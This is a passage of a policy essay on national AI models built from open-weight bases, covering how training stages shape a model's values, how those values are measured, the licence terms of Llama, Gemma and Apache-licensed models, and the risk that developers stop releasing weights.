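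For office work and ordinary programming, the best open-weight models are a real choice for an organisation that can host them or pay someone to do so. PYMNTS reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. National models built from scratch do not yet perform at this level.

The alternatives are weakest for work where the newest model has a decisive advantage. This includes much of cyber defence and, judging by CAISI's private test, the hardest software projects. AISI points out that open models' lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to prepare before the same skills become freely available.

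General advice to the public falls somewhere in between, and whether the alternatives are good enough probably depends on the language. A Salvadoran woman who asks about ending a pregnancy writes in Spanish, which has a vast amount of text online, so a good open-weight model should be able to explain the medical facts to her. Her clinic can supply the local details in the system prompt. However, none of the tests described here measured medical advice in Spanish, and a model that invents facts more often is a bigger risk for a patient than for a programmer, who can run the code to test it. A Thai speaker in 2024 had no comparable alternative. GPT-4o answered 73 per cent of the Thai questions in the Seoul study correctly, and no other model, local or foreign, scored above 64.

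## Can local training change the values a base model arrives with?

The multiple-choice questions in the Seoul study tested what models know about a country. A country that adapts an open-weight model to avoid a foreign developer's values also has to change the advice the model gives, for instance to a woman who writes that she is eight weeks pregnant.

Adaptation takes several steps, which differ in what they can change. SEA-LION is a good case because AI Singapore has adapted several base models in turn. Jais is a useful comparison because its developers trained it from scratch in 2023 and also adapted Meta's Llama 2 a year later.

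### Choosing a base

AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch too. Later versions start from Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen and, since September 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. The United Arab Emirates has also tried more than one approach, and its reasoning model K2-Think builds on Qwen 2.5. Consensus Drift counts 36 disclosed uses of a base model in national projects up to the end of 2025. American firms supplied the base model in nearly two-thirds of them.

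Developers have good reason to choose a base model for its test scores. Ng and colleagues chose Gemma 2 for the third version of SEA-LION because it did best on multilingual benchmarks. But a base model also brings preferences that these benchmarks don't measure. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in reward models, which are language models retrained to score answers in place of human raters during preference training. They put 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", to ten reward models, some made from Llama and some from Gemma, and recorded how each scored every word in its vocabulary.

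The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama-based models' included between three and four about relationships and about two about achievement. One developer used the same preference data on both bases, and the top answer was still "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The same split appeared in the underlying language models before any instruction training. In a comparison of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, it appeared in all 21 pairs and tended to grow with model size.

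SEA-LION's third version came in a Llama 3.1 edition and a Gemma 2 edition, so anyone who chose between them may also have chosen between these leanings. But one-word answers are a weak measure of values. A Thai school could not tell from a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" how either edition would advise a pupil who wants to leave home.

Builders also choose how much training their starting model has already had. Many developers publish one version of a model after pretraining and another after instruction and preference training. Ng and colleagues built their Llama edition on the second kind, which Meta had already trained on its own sample answers and refusals. *SEA-LION-v4.8* started from NVIDIA's pretrained versions, which left the SEA-LION team more of the instruction training to do.

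### The tokenizer

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A tokenizer that suits English may split other scripts into very small pieces. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8*, the Nemotron 3 tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as AI Singapore's previous one. The model is therefore trained on less Khmer text per billion tokens, and it can handle less of a Khmer conversation at once.

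AI Singapore kept the tokenizer anyway, because replacing it would have required changes to the model's input and output layers. But the Jais team roughly doubled the Llama 2 tokenizer's vocabulary by adding Arabic tokens. A better tokenizer lets the model learn more from local text in the next step, though it won't by itself change what the model says about abortion.

### Continued pretraining

Ng and colleagues trained their two base models on a further 200 billion tokens. After small trials with different mixtures, they chose 55 per cent Southeast Asian languages, 25 per cent English and 20 per cent computer code. The Southeast Asian share comes to 110 billion tokens, though it includes Simplified Chinese.

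This is a lot of text, but the base models had already been trained on far more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Google trained this size of Gemma 2 on about 8 trillion. The local text that AI Singapore added therefore makes up about 0.7 per cent of the Llama edition's training text and about 1.3 per cent of the Gemma edition's. The true shares are higher because the base models' training text already included some Southeast Asian text. The first Jais, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 395 billion tokens, 116 billion (29 per cent) of them Arabic. The largest model that the Jais team adapted from Llama 2 was trained on more than 300 billion Arabic tokens on top of Meta's 2 trillion, so about one token in seven was Arabic.

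Local text has more influence than these shares suggest, because a model is trained on it last and later training can overwrite the effects of earlier training. For example, Ng and colleagues found that continued pretraining weakened Llama's ability to follow instructions. They credit the English text in the mixture with limiting such losses. That English text may well protect the base model's values as well as its skills.

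Adaptation can improve a model's command of local languages. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests, the finished version of the larger model in *SEA-LION-v4.8* scored 56 in Tamil, against 22 for NVIDIA's finished model of the same size. In Burmese it scored 31 against 5. Part of SEA-HELM comes close to testing values, because it asks for culturally appropriate responses to situations Filipinos might meet, and native speakers helped design it. The larger model's cultural score in Filipino was 72, against 53 for NVIDIA's model. Adaptation can therefore teach a model what many Filipinos consider appropriate, but these scores don't show which side its answers favor when Filipinos disagree, or what its answers assume when nothing in the question points to the Philippines.

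Training a model from scratch in a country's own language may not be enough to keep out foreign values. Naous and colleagues (2024), whom Chae and colleagues cite, found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic text. One likely reason is that not all Arabic text is about Arab life, since it includes translations, film reviews, product descriptions and news from abroad. Chae and colleagues also cite a finding that extra training on Korean text does not necessarily improve a model's knowledge of Korean language and culture.

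### Instruction training

*Value Drifts* found that sample answers largely fix a model's stances. The researchers followed four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, through instruction training on one of two public datasets, either WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of model-generated practice tasks and answers. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They checked a sample of the labels by hand and agreed with 92 per cent.

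Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change coming in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration, but when the researchers picked out the examples closest to their questions, 72 per cent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

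A local trainer can change the stances a base model brings from pretraining with a fairly short period of instruction training. But whoever produces the sample answers also strongly influences the result.

### How a foreign model's values come back

SEA-LION's third version was trained on 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers. About 9.5 million of these were mainly English exercises in mathematics, reasoning and code. The other 7.3 million came from the SEA-Instruct collection. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generated 5 million of those in Southeast Asian languages, and the rest were in English. Ng and colleagues also mention examples that native Southeast Asians wrote by hand, but by this count those can only be a small part of the data.

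If a team asks a foreign model to write a hundred thousand questions and answers in Thai, the answers will reflect that model's habits, such as when it refuses, what it presents as balanced and when it tells people to put themselves first. The questions will reflect its picture of what people ask about. A Thai model trained to reproduce the answers learns the foreign model's habits along with the grammar, and a Thai reader may notice nothing foreign because the Thai is good. Translated data can pass on habits in the same way, and the Jais team used a good deal of it, including an Arabic translation of Alpaca.

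Removing the political questions from such data may not stop a model from picking up its teacher's political leaning. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.1 a known political leaning and used them as teachers for smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The smaller models picked up the leaning even though their training material contained no explicit questions of opinion.

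Recent versions of SEA-LION are also trained with a teacher model. In the method that *SEA-LION-v4.8* describes, SEA-LION writes an answer, and a much larger model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, evaluates it token by token. Training then moves SEA-LION towards what the larger model would have written. Afterwards, AI Singapore merges the result with one of NVIDIA's finished models by combining their parameters into a single set.

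Ng and colleagues also merged models, partly to recover skills that their own training had damaged. They merged Meta's finished Llama 3.1 back into the Llama edition twice. Merging may well restore some of the original values along with the skills, since it brings back the parameters that produced both. The table shows where each of the two versions uses other developers' models.

| Step | SEA-LION v3, Llama edition | SEA-LION v4.8, larger model |
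|---|---|---|
| Base | Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), already instruction-trained | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters), before instruction training |
| Continued pretraining | 200 billion tokens, 55 per cent in Southeast Asian languages | 33.5 billion tokens in English, Southeast Asian languages and code |
| Instruction training | 16.8 million pairs, 5 million of them generated by Gemma and Qwen models | Examples from SEA-Instruct, with a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron as teacher |
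| Preference training | One round on AI Singapore's own preference data | No separate round |
| Merging | With several models, including Meta's finished Llama 3.1 | With NVIDIA's finished Nemotron 3 Super |

AI Singapore had practical reasons for these choices. Finding enough people to write millions of good answers in Burmese or Lao would be slow and expensive, and a weaker model would have been less useful. Using a foreign teacher doesn't prove that SEA-LION has foreign values, and neither technical report compares the model's stances with those of its base or its teacher. But a government that adapts a model to reflect its own values should be uneasy about taking the base, the teacher and the merging partner from one American company.

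### Preference training

Preference training seems a natural stage for adding local values, since a trainer can ask local people to compare answers. The popular datasets tested in *Value Drifts* had little effect on the model's values at this stage because their preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style. The researchers then made a dataset of answers that differed in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer in favour of something and another against it.

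With this data, the outcome depended on the algorithm. When training rewarded supportive answers on immigration, DPO shifted the smallest Llama model towards support by 0.53, SimPO shifted it by 0.15, and PPO did not shift it at all. The researchers ran PPO with a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. SimPO stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. Even DPO moved the model only part of the way towards a stance that instruction training had made unlikely.

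Ng and colleagues used SimPO for SEA-LION's third version. If the preference data had opposed the stances the model learned in earlier training stages, SimPO would probably have kept the change small.

### The system prompt

A system prompt is the easiest way to change a model's behaviour because it needs no training. How much it can change the model's underlying preferences seems to depend on how consistently earlier training reinforced them.

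Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 in stages on questions that divide American Democrats and Republicans, and then tried to change the finished models' answers. One intervention, which they call an override, is applied while the model is in use and doesn't change its parameters. It changed 58 per cent of the answers from models that had stayed neutral through two stages of training, but only 2 per cent of those from models that leaned Republican after both stages.

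Models also changed their answers more often when later training had reversed their original leaning. If a ministry retrains a base model to say the opposite of what it used to say, a user who knows how to phrase a request might get the old answer back more easily than the ministry expects.

### Measuring whether values have changed

To find out whether any of these steps worked, a government needs to measure the model's values, and standard questionnaires for people are a poor guide. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Meyer and colleagues in which general answering habits, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, explained 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in models' responses, compared with 9 to 16 per cent for people.

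Didenko and colleagues instead use 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Half contrast sacred with secular values and half contrast obedience with personal emancipation, the two dimensions of a well-known map of world cultures by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. A model's score is the share of its answers on the secular or the emancipative side. The researchers tested twenty models in English and eleven of these in Russian as well.

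The models ranked in much the same order across themes, languages and roles, but their scores varied a great deal. On average, they chose the secular or emancipative side 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57 per cent of the time when acting on a user's behalf. One Russian model, A-vibe, moved by half the scale on sacred and secular values when its role changed. A ministry that tested a model only as a commentator could therefore badly misjudge how it would behave as an assistant. Switching from English to Russian changed scores much less, by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

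The test did not reword its scenarios to see whether the scores changed, and that may be the most important check. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of other benchmarks by Mizrahi and colleagues. For 15 of the 25 tasks in that study, models ranked in roughly opposite orders under at least two wordings of the same instruction. Cultural scores may be less sensitive to wording, but *GYROval* gives no evidence either way.

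The test has two other weaknesses. The secular or emancipative option was listed second in 92 per cent of the cases where a simple word check could identify it, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look modern and liberal. Also, no people took the test, so it can't show whether a model's values are closer to those of Russians or Americans.

With those cautions, the results offer little support for the idea that a model's nationality determines its values. Averaged over the four roles, the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat 2 Max chose the second option 67 and 62 per cent of the time. Among the American models, Llama 4 Maverick chose it 57 per cent of the time, GPT-5 58 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 84 per cent. The spread among the American models was wider than the gap between GPT-5 and either Russian model.

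### Changing the answers you know about

A defender of adaptation can concede most of this and still argue that targeted retraining works. If a health ministry dislikes a particular answer, it can write a few thousand better ones and train the model on them.

Liu and colleagues provide good evidence that further training can shift a model's political leaning. They took American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They rewrote each training question in 25 ways and trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 on different mixtures of the two groups' answers, from all of one group's to all of the other's. The resulting models ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. They then tried to bring each version back to the middle. A second round of instruction training on a nearly even mixture did so every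 time. DPO left more of the original leaning in place and needed a clear majority of opposing answers to undo a strong one. When the training sequence included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture could restore balance in some versions.

So a trainer who knows which answers to change, and picks a suitable method, can expect to change them. But the researchers had introduced the leanings in this experiment themselves, and a default learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining may be harder to remove.

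On the questions the training covered, all the methods also exaggerated the majority's share of opinion in the data, at least when the models answered without reasoning first. This matters for minorities, because a model trained to reflect a country split 70 to 30 would side with the majority more than 70 per cent of the time. The methods that gave the most predictable control over a model's leaning were among those that exaggerated most.

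Political defaults in Chinese models are the best-known case for targeted retraining. In *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, Govrin says DeepSeek V3.2 reduces the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square to "some activities" aimed at social stability. He says Moonshot's Kimi answers the same question honestly, so the evasions depend more on the developer than on the country. Govrin runs an AI company and gives no source for his test scores, but his distinction between the two developers is plausible.

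Retraining can change some of these defaults. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions the original had avoided. Perplexity could do this because it began with a list of subjects known to be censored in China. A country that adapts a Chinese base model can make a similar list, and those who adapt American models can list the subjects on which they find those models too liberal or too cautious.

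### Finding the defaults nobody has looked for

Liu and colleagues found that retraining also moved their models' answers towards the training data on questions it had not covered, but less far. Once one side supplied more than about 70 per cent of the examples, adding more made little further difference. A Salvadoran ministry that retrained a model on abortion and immigration would probably also shift its answers on divorce or the care of elderly parents, but could not say by how much.

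Local training may also change a model in ways nobody intended. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one model to favour coastal American sports teams and another to favour southern ones, expecting each to drift towards the politics of its region. Both models changed their answers to many political questions, but in much the same way and with no clear lean to the left or right. The researchers suspect that the models had mainly learned to state opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. If so, training a model to be warm and definite about local food could also make it more definite about elections.

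Christian and colleagues found the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" because they scored every word in the models' vocabularies instead of asking only about known controversies. Nobody could have known beforehand to test for it. They also trained their own reward models from both base models, using different sources and amounts of preference data, and describe the difference as "surprisingly durable".

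A developer who trains a model from scratch doesn't inherit a base model's values but faces a similar problem. The developer can inspect the training text and choose the sample answers, which someone adapting another developer's model usually can't fully do. But nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, and any sample answers taken from a foreign model can pass on its defaults.

A more practical approach is to ask the base model and the adapted one the same few thousand everyday questions and see which answers changed. The questions should come from local people rather than a list of controversies, and testers should vary the wording and the role, since either could change the result. Where both models give the same advice, people from different parts of the country can judge whether they would give it themselves. AI Singapore already works with native speakers who could do this.

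Such a test would be most useful on questions that nobody thinks of as political. The ministry will certainly check how its model answers a woman who is eight weeks pregnant, but it is much less likely to check how the model answers a nineteen-year-old who asks whether to take a job abroad or stay with her grandmother. Her answer may still be the one the base model would have given.

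## What licences and acceptable use policies still forbid

A ministry that retrained every default it disliked might still not be free to use the resulting model as it wants. The base model's developer cannot recall a model it has released, but it can set legal conditions on its use, and these usually also apply to any model made from it. The conditions appear in the licence, which permits others to copy and change the model, and often in an attached acceptable use policy.

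### Standard licences and developers' own terms

Some developers release their models under a standard open-source licence, usually Apache 2.0 or the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell or pass on the model for any purpose as long as they keep the legal notices. Other developers write their own terms, which grant much the same permissions free of charge, with some exceptions. The table compares Apache 2.0 with Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), including their use policies.

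| Term | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A long list, including military uses and running critical infrastructure | Much the same list, plus removing safety measures | None |
| User limit | Above 700 million monthly users, Meta's permission | Same | None |
| Excluded regions | None | EU companies and individuals, for multimodal models | None |
| Naming duty | "Built with Llama" on products; "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name | Same | Keep existing notices |
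| Termination | Meta may terminate for breach, and the user must delete the model | Same | Copyright permission is irrevocable |
| Law and courts | California | California | Not specified |
| Power to amend | No express power, but the use policy is on a web page that Meta controls | Same | None over a version already released |

The user limit hardly affects governments. Meta counts users only in the month before it releases a model, so a public service that grew later would not need permission. When the limit first appeared with Llama 2, Fortune (2023) described it as a way to lock out rivals.

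The regional exclusion matters more. Multimodal models handle images as well as text, and the main Llama 4 models are all of this kind. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, companies and individuals based in the European Union get no right to use or adapt them, though they may use products that contain them. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company from outside the EU may build such a product and sell it there. A Californian firm could therefore adapt Llama 4 for Greek schools, while a Greek firm could not. This is the reverse of what defenders of exit need, because Greeks could use the model but not change it. (Whether a public research institute counts as a "company" is unclear.)

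Meta's terms also change from one version to the next. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (kemitchell, 2024) compares the licences Meta issued in April and July. The July licence had tighter wording on when a derived model must carry the Llama name, came with a new use policy, and dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models. Anyone planning a national model around the April terms would have faced different ones three months later.

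It is less clear whether Meta can change the terms of a model people have already downloaded. Each licence incorporates a use policy on a separate web page, and Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* refers readers to "the most recent copy" there. Meta could argue that later edits bind existing users, and users could reply that they accepted only the version in force when they downloaded the model.

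Most of the other large developers have moved towards standard licences, as this comparison of releases shows.

| Developer | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 (2025): own terms | Muse Glimmer (2026): Apache 2.0 |
| Google | Gemma 2 (2024): own terms, with a list of prohibited uses | Gemma 4 (2026): Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B (2024): own terms, with permission needed above 100 million monthly users | Qwen3 (2025): Apache 2.0 |
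| DeepSeek | V3 (2024): own terms, with no military use and Chinese law | R1 (2025): MIT |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 (2024): non-commercial research only, unless the user buys a licence | Mistral Large 3 (2025): Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (2025): MIT, but products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name | Kimi K2.5 (2026): similar terms |

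An adapted national model is generally covered by its base model's licence terms. The Llama edition of SEA-LION's third version comes under Meta's licence and the Gemma edition under Google's, so choosing between them also meant choosing between legal conditions. The first Jais had no base model, and its developers released it under Apache 2.0.

### Krikri and its Californian courts

Greece's national model shows how these clauses work together. The Institute for Language and Speech Processing (ILSP), part of the publicly funded Athena Research Center, built its first Greek model, Meltemi, on Mistral 7B. Athena says it released Meltemi under Apache 2.0. ILSP switched to Llama 3.1 for the successor, Krikri.

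The new model, Krikri, was much better than Meltemi at following instructions in Greek. One version scored 67.5 per cent on a test of this and Meltemi scored 32.7, according to ILSP's *Llama Krikri 8B Instruct v1.5*. But changing the base model also brought in Meta's conditions. ILSP's *Celebrating International Greek Language Day* (2025), which announced the model, names the Llama 3.1 licence. ILSP's *Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes the same licence as permissive and open-source, and Athena Research Center's *Llama-Krikri* advertises a model free of the restrictions of commercial ones. Meta calls its terms a "bespoke commercial license". A Greek official who relied on the institute's description could easily miss the conditions the ministry was agreeing to.

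If the Greek health ministry downloaded Krikri and ran it in public clinics, it would be bound by Meta's terms, just as ILSP is, because the agreement covers anyone who uses any part of the Llama materials. ILSP owns its modifications, but Meta keeps its rights in the Llama materials they are based on. Because Greece is in the European Economic Area, the other party to the agreement is Meta's Irish subsidiary.

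Some of the duties, such as the naming rule, are trivial. The full name, Llama-Krikri, meets that rule. ILSP's annual report also mentions a speech model called VOX-KRIKRI, which seems to break the rule if the institute distributes it under that name, though Meta seems unlikely to sue.

The clause on lawsuits is more serious. A licensee loses its rights if it sues Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its output infringes the licensee's own intellectual property. Public bodies own a lot of intellectual property, such as textbooks and broadcasting archives. A Greek public broadcaster that used Krikri to write subtitles would lose the right to use it if it sued Meta, claiming that Llama had been trained on its programmes without permission. Licensees must also cover Meta against third-party claims over their use of the model.

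Meta may end the agreement if it thinks the ministry has broken the terms, and the ministry must then delete the model. Meta does not have to give notice, allow time to fix the problem or consult an independent body. The ministry could dispute the breach, but only in California's courts and under Californian law, even though the ministry is Greek and the Meta company it would be suing is Irish. The Llama editions of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI are in much the same position, except that the licensor is Meta's American parent company.

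Krikri may have a second licensor, because ILSP used Google's Gemma 2 to generate some of the model's training text. Under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, anyone who adds terms to a derivative of Gemma must not contradict Google's, and the uses that Google prohibits remain prohibited. The terms also count models trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly as derivatives. It is debatable whether Krikri meets that definition, but a careful lawyer would check both Meta's and Google's policies.

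### What Meta's policy rules out

Much of Meta's list covers acts that are illegal almost everywhere, such as fraud, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children. A few items cover matters that a country might expect to decide for itself.

Meta forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. In its example, an electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid but may use it for work unrelated to running the grid. A Greek utility could therefore let Krikri answer questions about bills but not help balance the supply of power. There are good safety reasons to keep a small language model away from a power grid, but a Greek regulator is at least as well placed as Meta to weigh them.

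Meta also forbids uses "related to" the military and warfare, which seems to include harmless work such as translating a manual for army cooks. ILSP itself leads the translation part of ARCHER, a European Defence Fund project that evaluates language technology for defence. ILSP does not claim to use Krikri in ARCHER, and the ban would be a reason not to.

Meta's policy for Llama does not mention abortion, but it forbids using the model to encourage or further unlawful activity, so what it allows could depend on local law. In Greece, where abortion is legal at eight weeks, a clinic's model can tell a woman who is eight weeks pregnant where to go. In El Salvador, a women's group that used a Llama-based model to help her find an abortion would arguably breach the policy. Meta imposes no view of its own on abortion, but in effect it adds a contractual penalty to whatever the local state forbids.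 That suits the Salvadoran government and leaves Salvadorans who disagree with it worse off. The group could argue that California law governs the agreement and that abortion is legal there, but it would have to do so in a Californian court.

Llama 4's policy has a clause, absent from Llama 3.1's, that comes closer to setting a model's values directly. It forbids users to intentionally "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to enable functions that Meta has disabled. If a trained refusal counts as a safety measure, a ministry that retrained Llama 4 to answer questions it used to refuse could be breaking its agreement. Meta would presumably not object to a model that explained Greek abortion law, but the wording leaves Meta to make the first judgement about which refusals are safety measures and which only reflect Californian norms. The adapted models in the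 Seoul study probably wouldn't breach the clause, because they lost some of their refusals as an unintended side effect of other training.

### An exemption for some armies

In November 2024 Meta announced that it would let American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, use Llama. It extended this permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and EU institutions.

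Meta's Llama 4 policy, dated April 2025, still bans military use, although Meta had granted the first exemption five months earlier. Governments without an exemption must ask Meta for permission. Meta invites their agencies to write to it about prohibited uses and considers requests case by case.

Italy's army therefore has permission, while the Greek army, which Meta did not name, may have to request it unless Meta treats NATO membership as sufficient. Meta published no test that a country could meet and offered no appeal to those it left out. In republican terms, this is a power to interfere at will, even if Meta has so far used it to permit more. A defender of Meta can reasonably reply that a company may choose whom it helps to arm, and that a selective exemption is safer than none or a general one. However, Meta's first choices followed its own government's alliances quite closely, which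 would not reassure a country outside them.

### Whether anyone enforces the terms

Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces, unless they publish it or send it to Meta. Its use policies list an email address for reporting violations, so enforcement depends largely on someone noticing a violation and reporting it.

A few days before Meta announced the first exemption, news outlets reported that researchers with links to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not switch the chatbot off, and a Chinese military institute was very unlikely to delete its files to comply with a Californian contract. The episode suggests that the ban is least effective against the users it was presumably meant to stop.

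A Greek ministry is much easier to hold to the terms. It publishes its tenders, employs lawyers who read contracts, and answers to auditors who may ask whether it complies. It is likely to avoid forbidden uses, and even doubtful ones, so the clauses can shape what scrupulous public bodies do with AI even if Meta never enforces them.

It is also unclear how many of these terms a court would uphold. Software licences normally rest on copyright, so anyone who copies a program without accepting the conditions infringes the owner's rights. American courts have held that copyright requires a human author. People write the training code, but an algorithm sets the numbers that make up the weights, so it is doubtful that the weights have a human author. European law also protects some databases that required heavy investment, but a file of weights does not clearly qualify as one. Meta's licence leaves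 the question open by granting permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" without identifying them.

If Meta has no such rights, it still has a contract with whoever accepted the terms, but that gives it less control over the model. A contract does not normally bind a recipient who got the file from someone else and never agreed to anything, although Meta's terms count using the model as agreement. Because Meta gives the model away, it would also find it hard to prove a financial loss. If it won in California, it would probably still have to ask a Greek court to enforce the judgment against a Greek public body.

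These doubts are less useful to governments than to hobbyists. A ministry would take a considerable risk if it built a service for every clinic in the country on the assumption that the licence is void, and few legal departments would approve it.

### How far Apache and MIT remove the problem

Defenders of open weights answer that people can choose a base model without such terms. Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence do not list forbidden uses, name a foreign court in advance or leave permissions to the developer's discretion. This answer became considerably stronger in 2026, when *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that Google's newest open models, which range from versions for small devices to one with 31 billion parameters, come under Apache 2.0.

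Meta did the same in August with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* also mentions a usage policy, but the only uses it describes as forbidden are those that break the law or the Apache licence. Muse Glimmer accepts images, so Greek developers whom Meta shut out of Llama 4 now have a multimodal model from Meta. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the open-source organisation OpenUK, as calling the model "markedly different from Llama" in its licensing. She added that it is not fully open source, because Meta withheld the training data and code.

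National models do not yet reflect this change. Consensus Drift lists the licences of the 50 model projects in CNAS's index as of January 2026.

| Status | Projects |
|---|---|
| Weights released under a permissive licence | 26 |
| Weights released with restrictions, such as non-commercial use only | 11 |
| Announced as open but not yet released | 6 |
| Closed | 3 |
| Unclear | 4 |

Just over half of the projects are permissively licensed, or 70 per cent of those that have released weights. The permissively licensed projects include models that governments trained from scratch, whose builders can choose any licence. CNAS lists South Korea's A.X K1, for example, as an Apache 2.0 model.

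Projects that adapt someone else's model are more likely to face use restrictions. Of the 36 disclosed uses of a base model, 14 involve Llama and 6 involve Gemma, so at least 20 (56 per cent) began from a family that had its own list of forbidden uses at the time. Another 15 (42 per cent) used Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model under the MIT licence. The share with a permissive base may be somewhat lower, because Mistral and Alibaba also released some models on stricter terms. The count of 26 permissive national models may also be too high, because some could carry Meta's conditions if other builders describe a Llama licence as ILSP does.

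The new licences do not change the old ones. Meta still posts the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) with the same rules on termination and Californian courts, and Krikri remains under the 2024 terms for Llama 3.1. A developer that releases one model under Apache 2.0 is also free to choose a different licence for the next.

But a country that doesn't want to be bound by Meta's terms can now build on another model without Meta's agreement. ILSP could rebuild Krikri on Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer. It would have to repeat the continued pretraining, which took 110 billion tokens for the current model, and then the instruction and preference training. It already has the Greek texts and nearly 1.5 million pairs of instructions and answers, though it would need to check the terms on any pairs that other companies' models generated. Rebuilding would take money and computing time, and a ministry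 that only wants to translate letters or answer patients' questions may never find Meta's terms troublesome enough to justify it.

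## Can the supply of open weights be cut off?

The Greek institute behind Krikri can rebuild its model on a new base only if somebody has published one. The Apache 2.0 license protects people who already have a model, but it doesn't oblige the developer to release another. In 2026 Meta and Alibaba each withheld the weights of a flagship model, and the American and Chinese governments both moved to control who abroad could access their companies' best models.

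### Who supplies the bases

Of the 25 national model projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Llama. CNAS lists Mistral, Google and Alibaba as the next most common suppliers. It counts a project that uses several base models under each one.

Dependence on Meta could be lower than this suggests or much higher. CNAS tracks about 63 model projects, 21 of which built their models from scratch. The other 42 or so presumably adapted existing models, but 17 of them do not disclose which. Meta's share of the adapted models could therefore range from a third (14 of 42), if none of those 17 used Llama, to nearly three-quarters (31 of 42), if all of them did.

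Among these projects, the most common base from outside the United States is therefore French. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* reports, however, that Chinese models dominate open-weight use worldwide, and warns that Europeans who adopt them uncritically are only exchanging one dependency for another.

### From Muse Spark to Hugging Face

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as the successor to Llama 4 but kept the weights, judging the model unsuitable for open release. The governments that had built on Llama had no say in this, and Meta offered them no newer open model to move to. The daily.dev essay summary *Open weights are quietly closing up* reports that by May Alibaba was also putting more of its models behind a paid online service. The essay compares open weights to generic medicines, which hold down the price of branded ones.

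On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful closed models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone until 1 July, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, calls the measure a request, while *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, calls it an export-control order.

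The order did not affect people who ran downloaded models. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. R Street's *Model Panic*, which argues against American restrictions on open models, puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models, though CAISI's private coding test found a much wider gap. The timing supports the case for exit, since no government could have switched off a copy of GLM-5.2 already on a ministry's machines. But a government that acts before the weights are published can stop an open release as easily as a closed service.

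Meta partly reversed course in August with Muse Glimmer. At about 30 billion parameters, the model is nearly four times the size of Krikri and large enough for many national projects. But it is not Meta's best model, and a developer can keep publishing weights every year while the gap between its published and private models grows.

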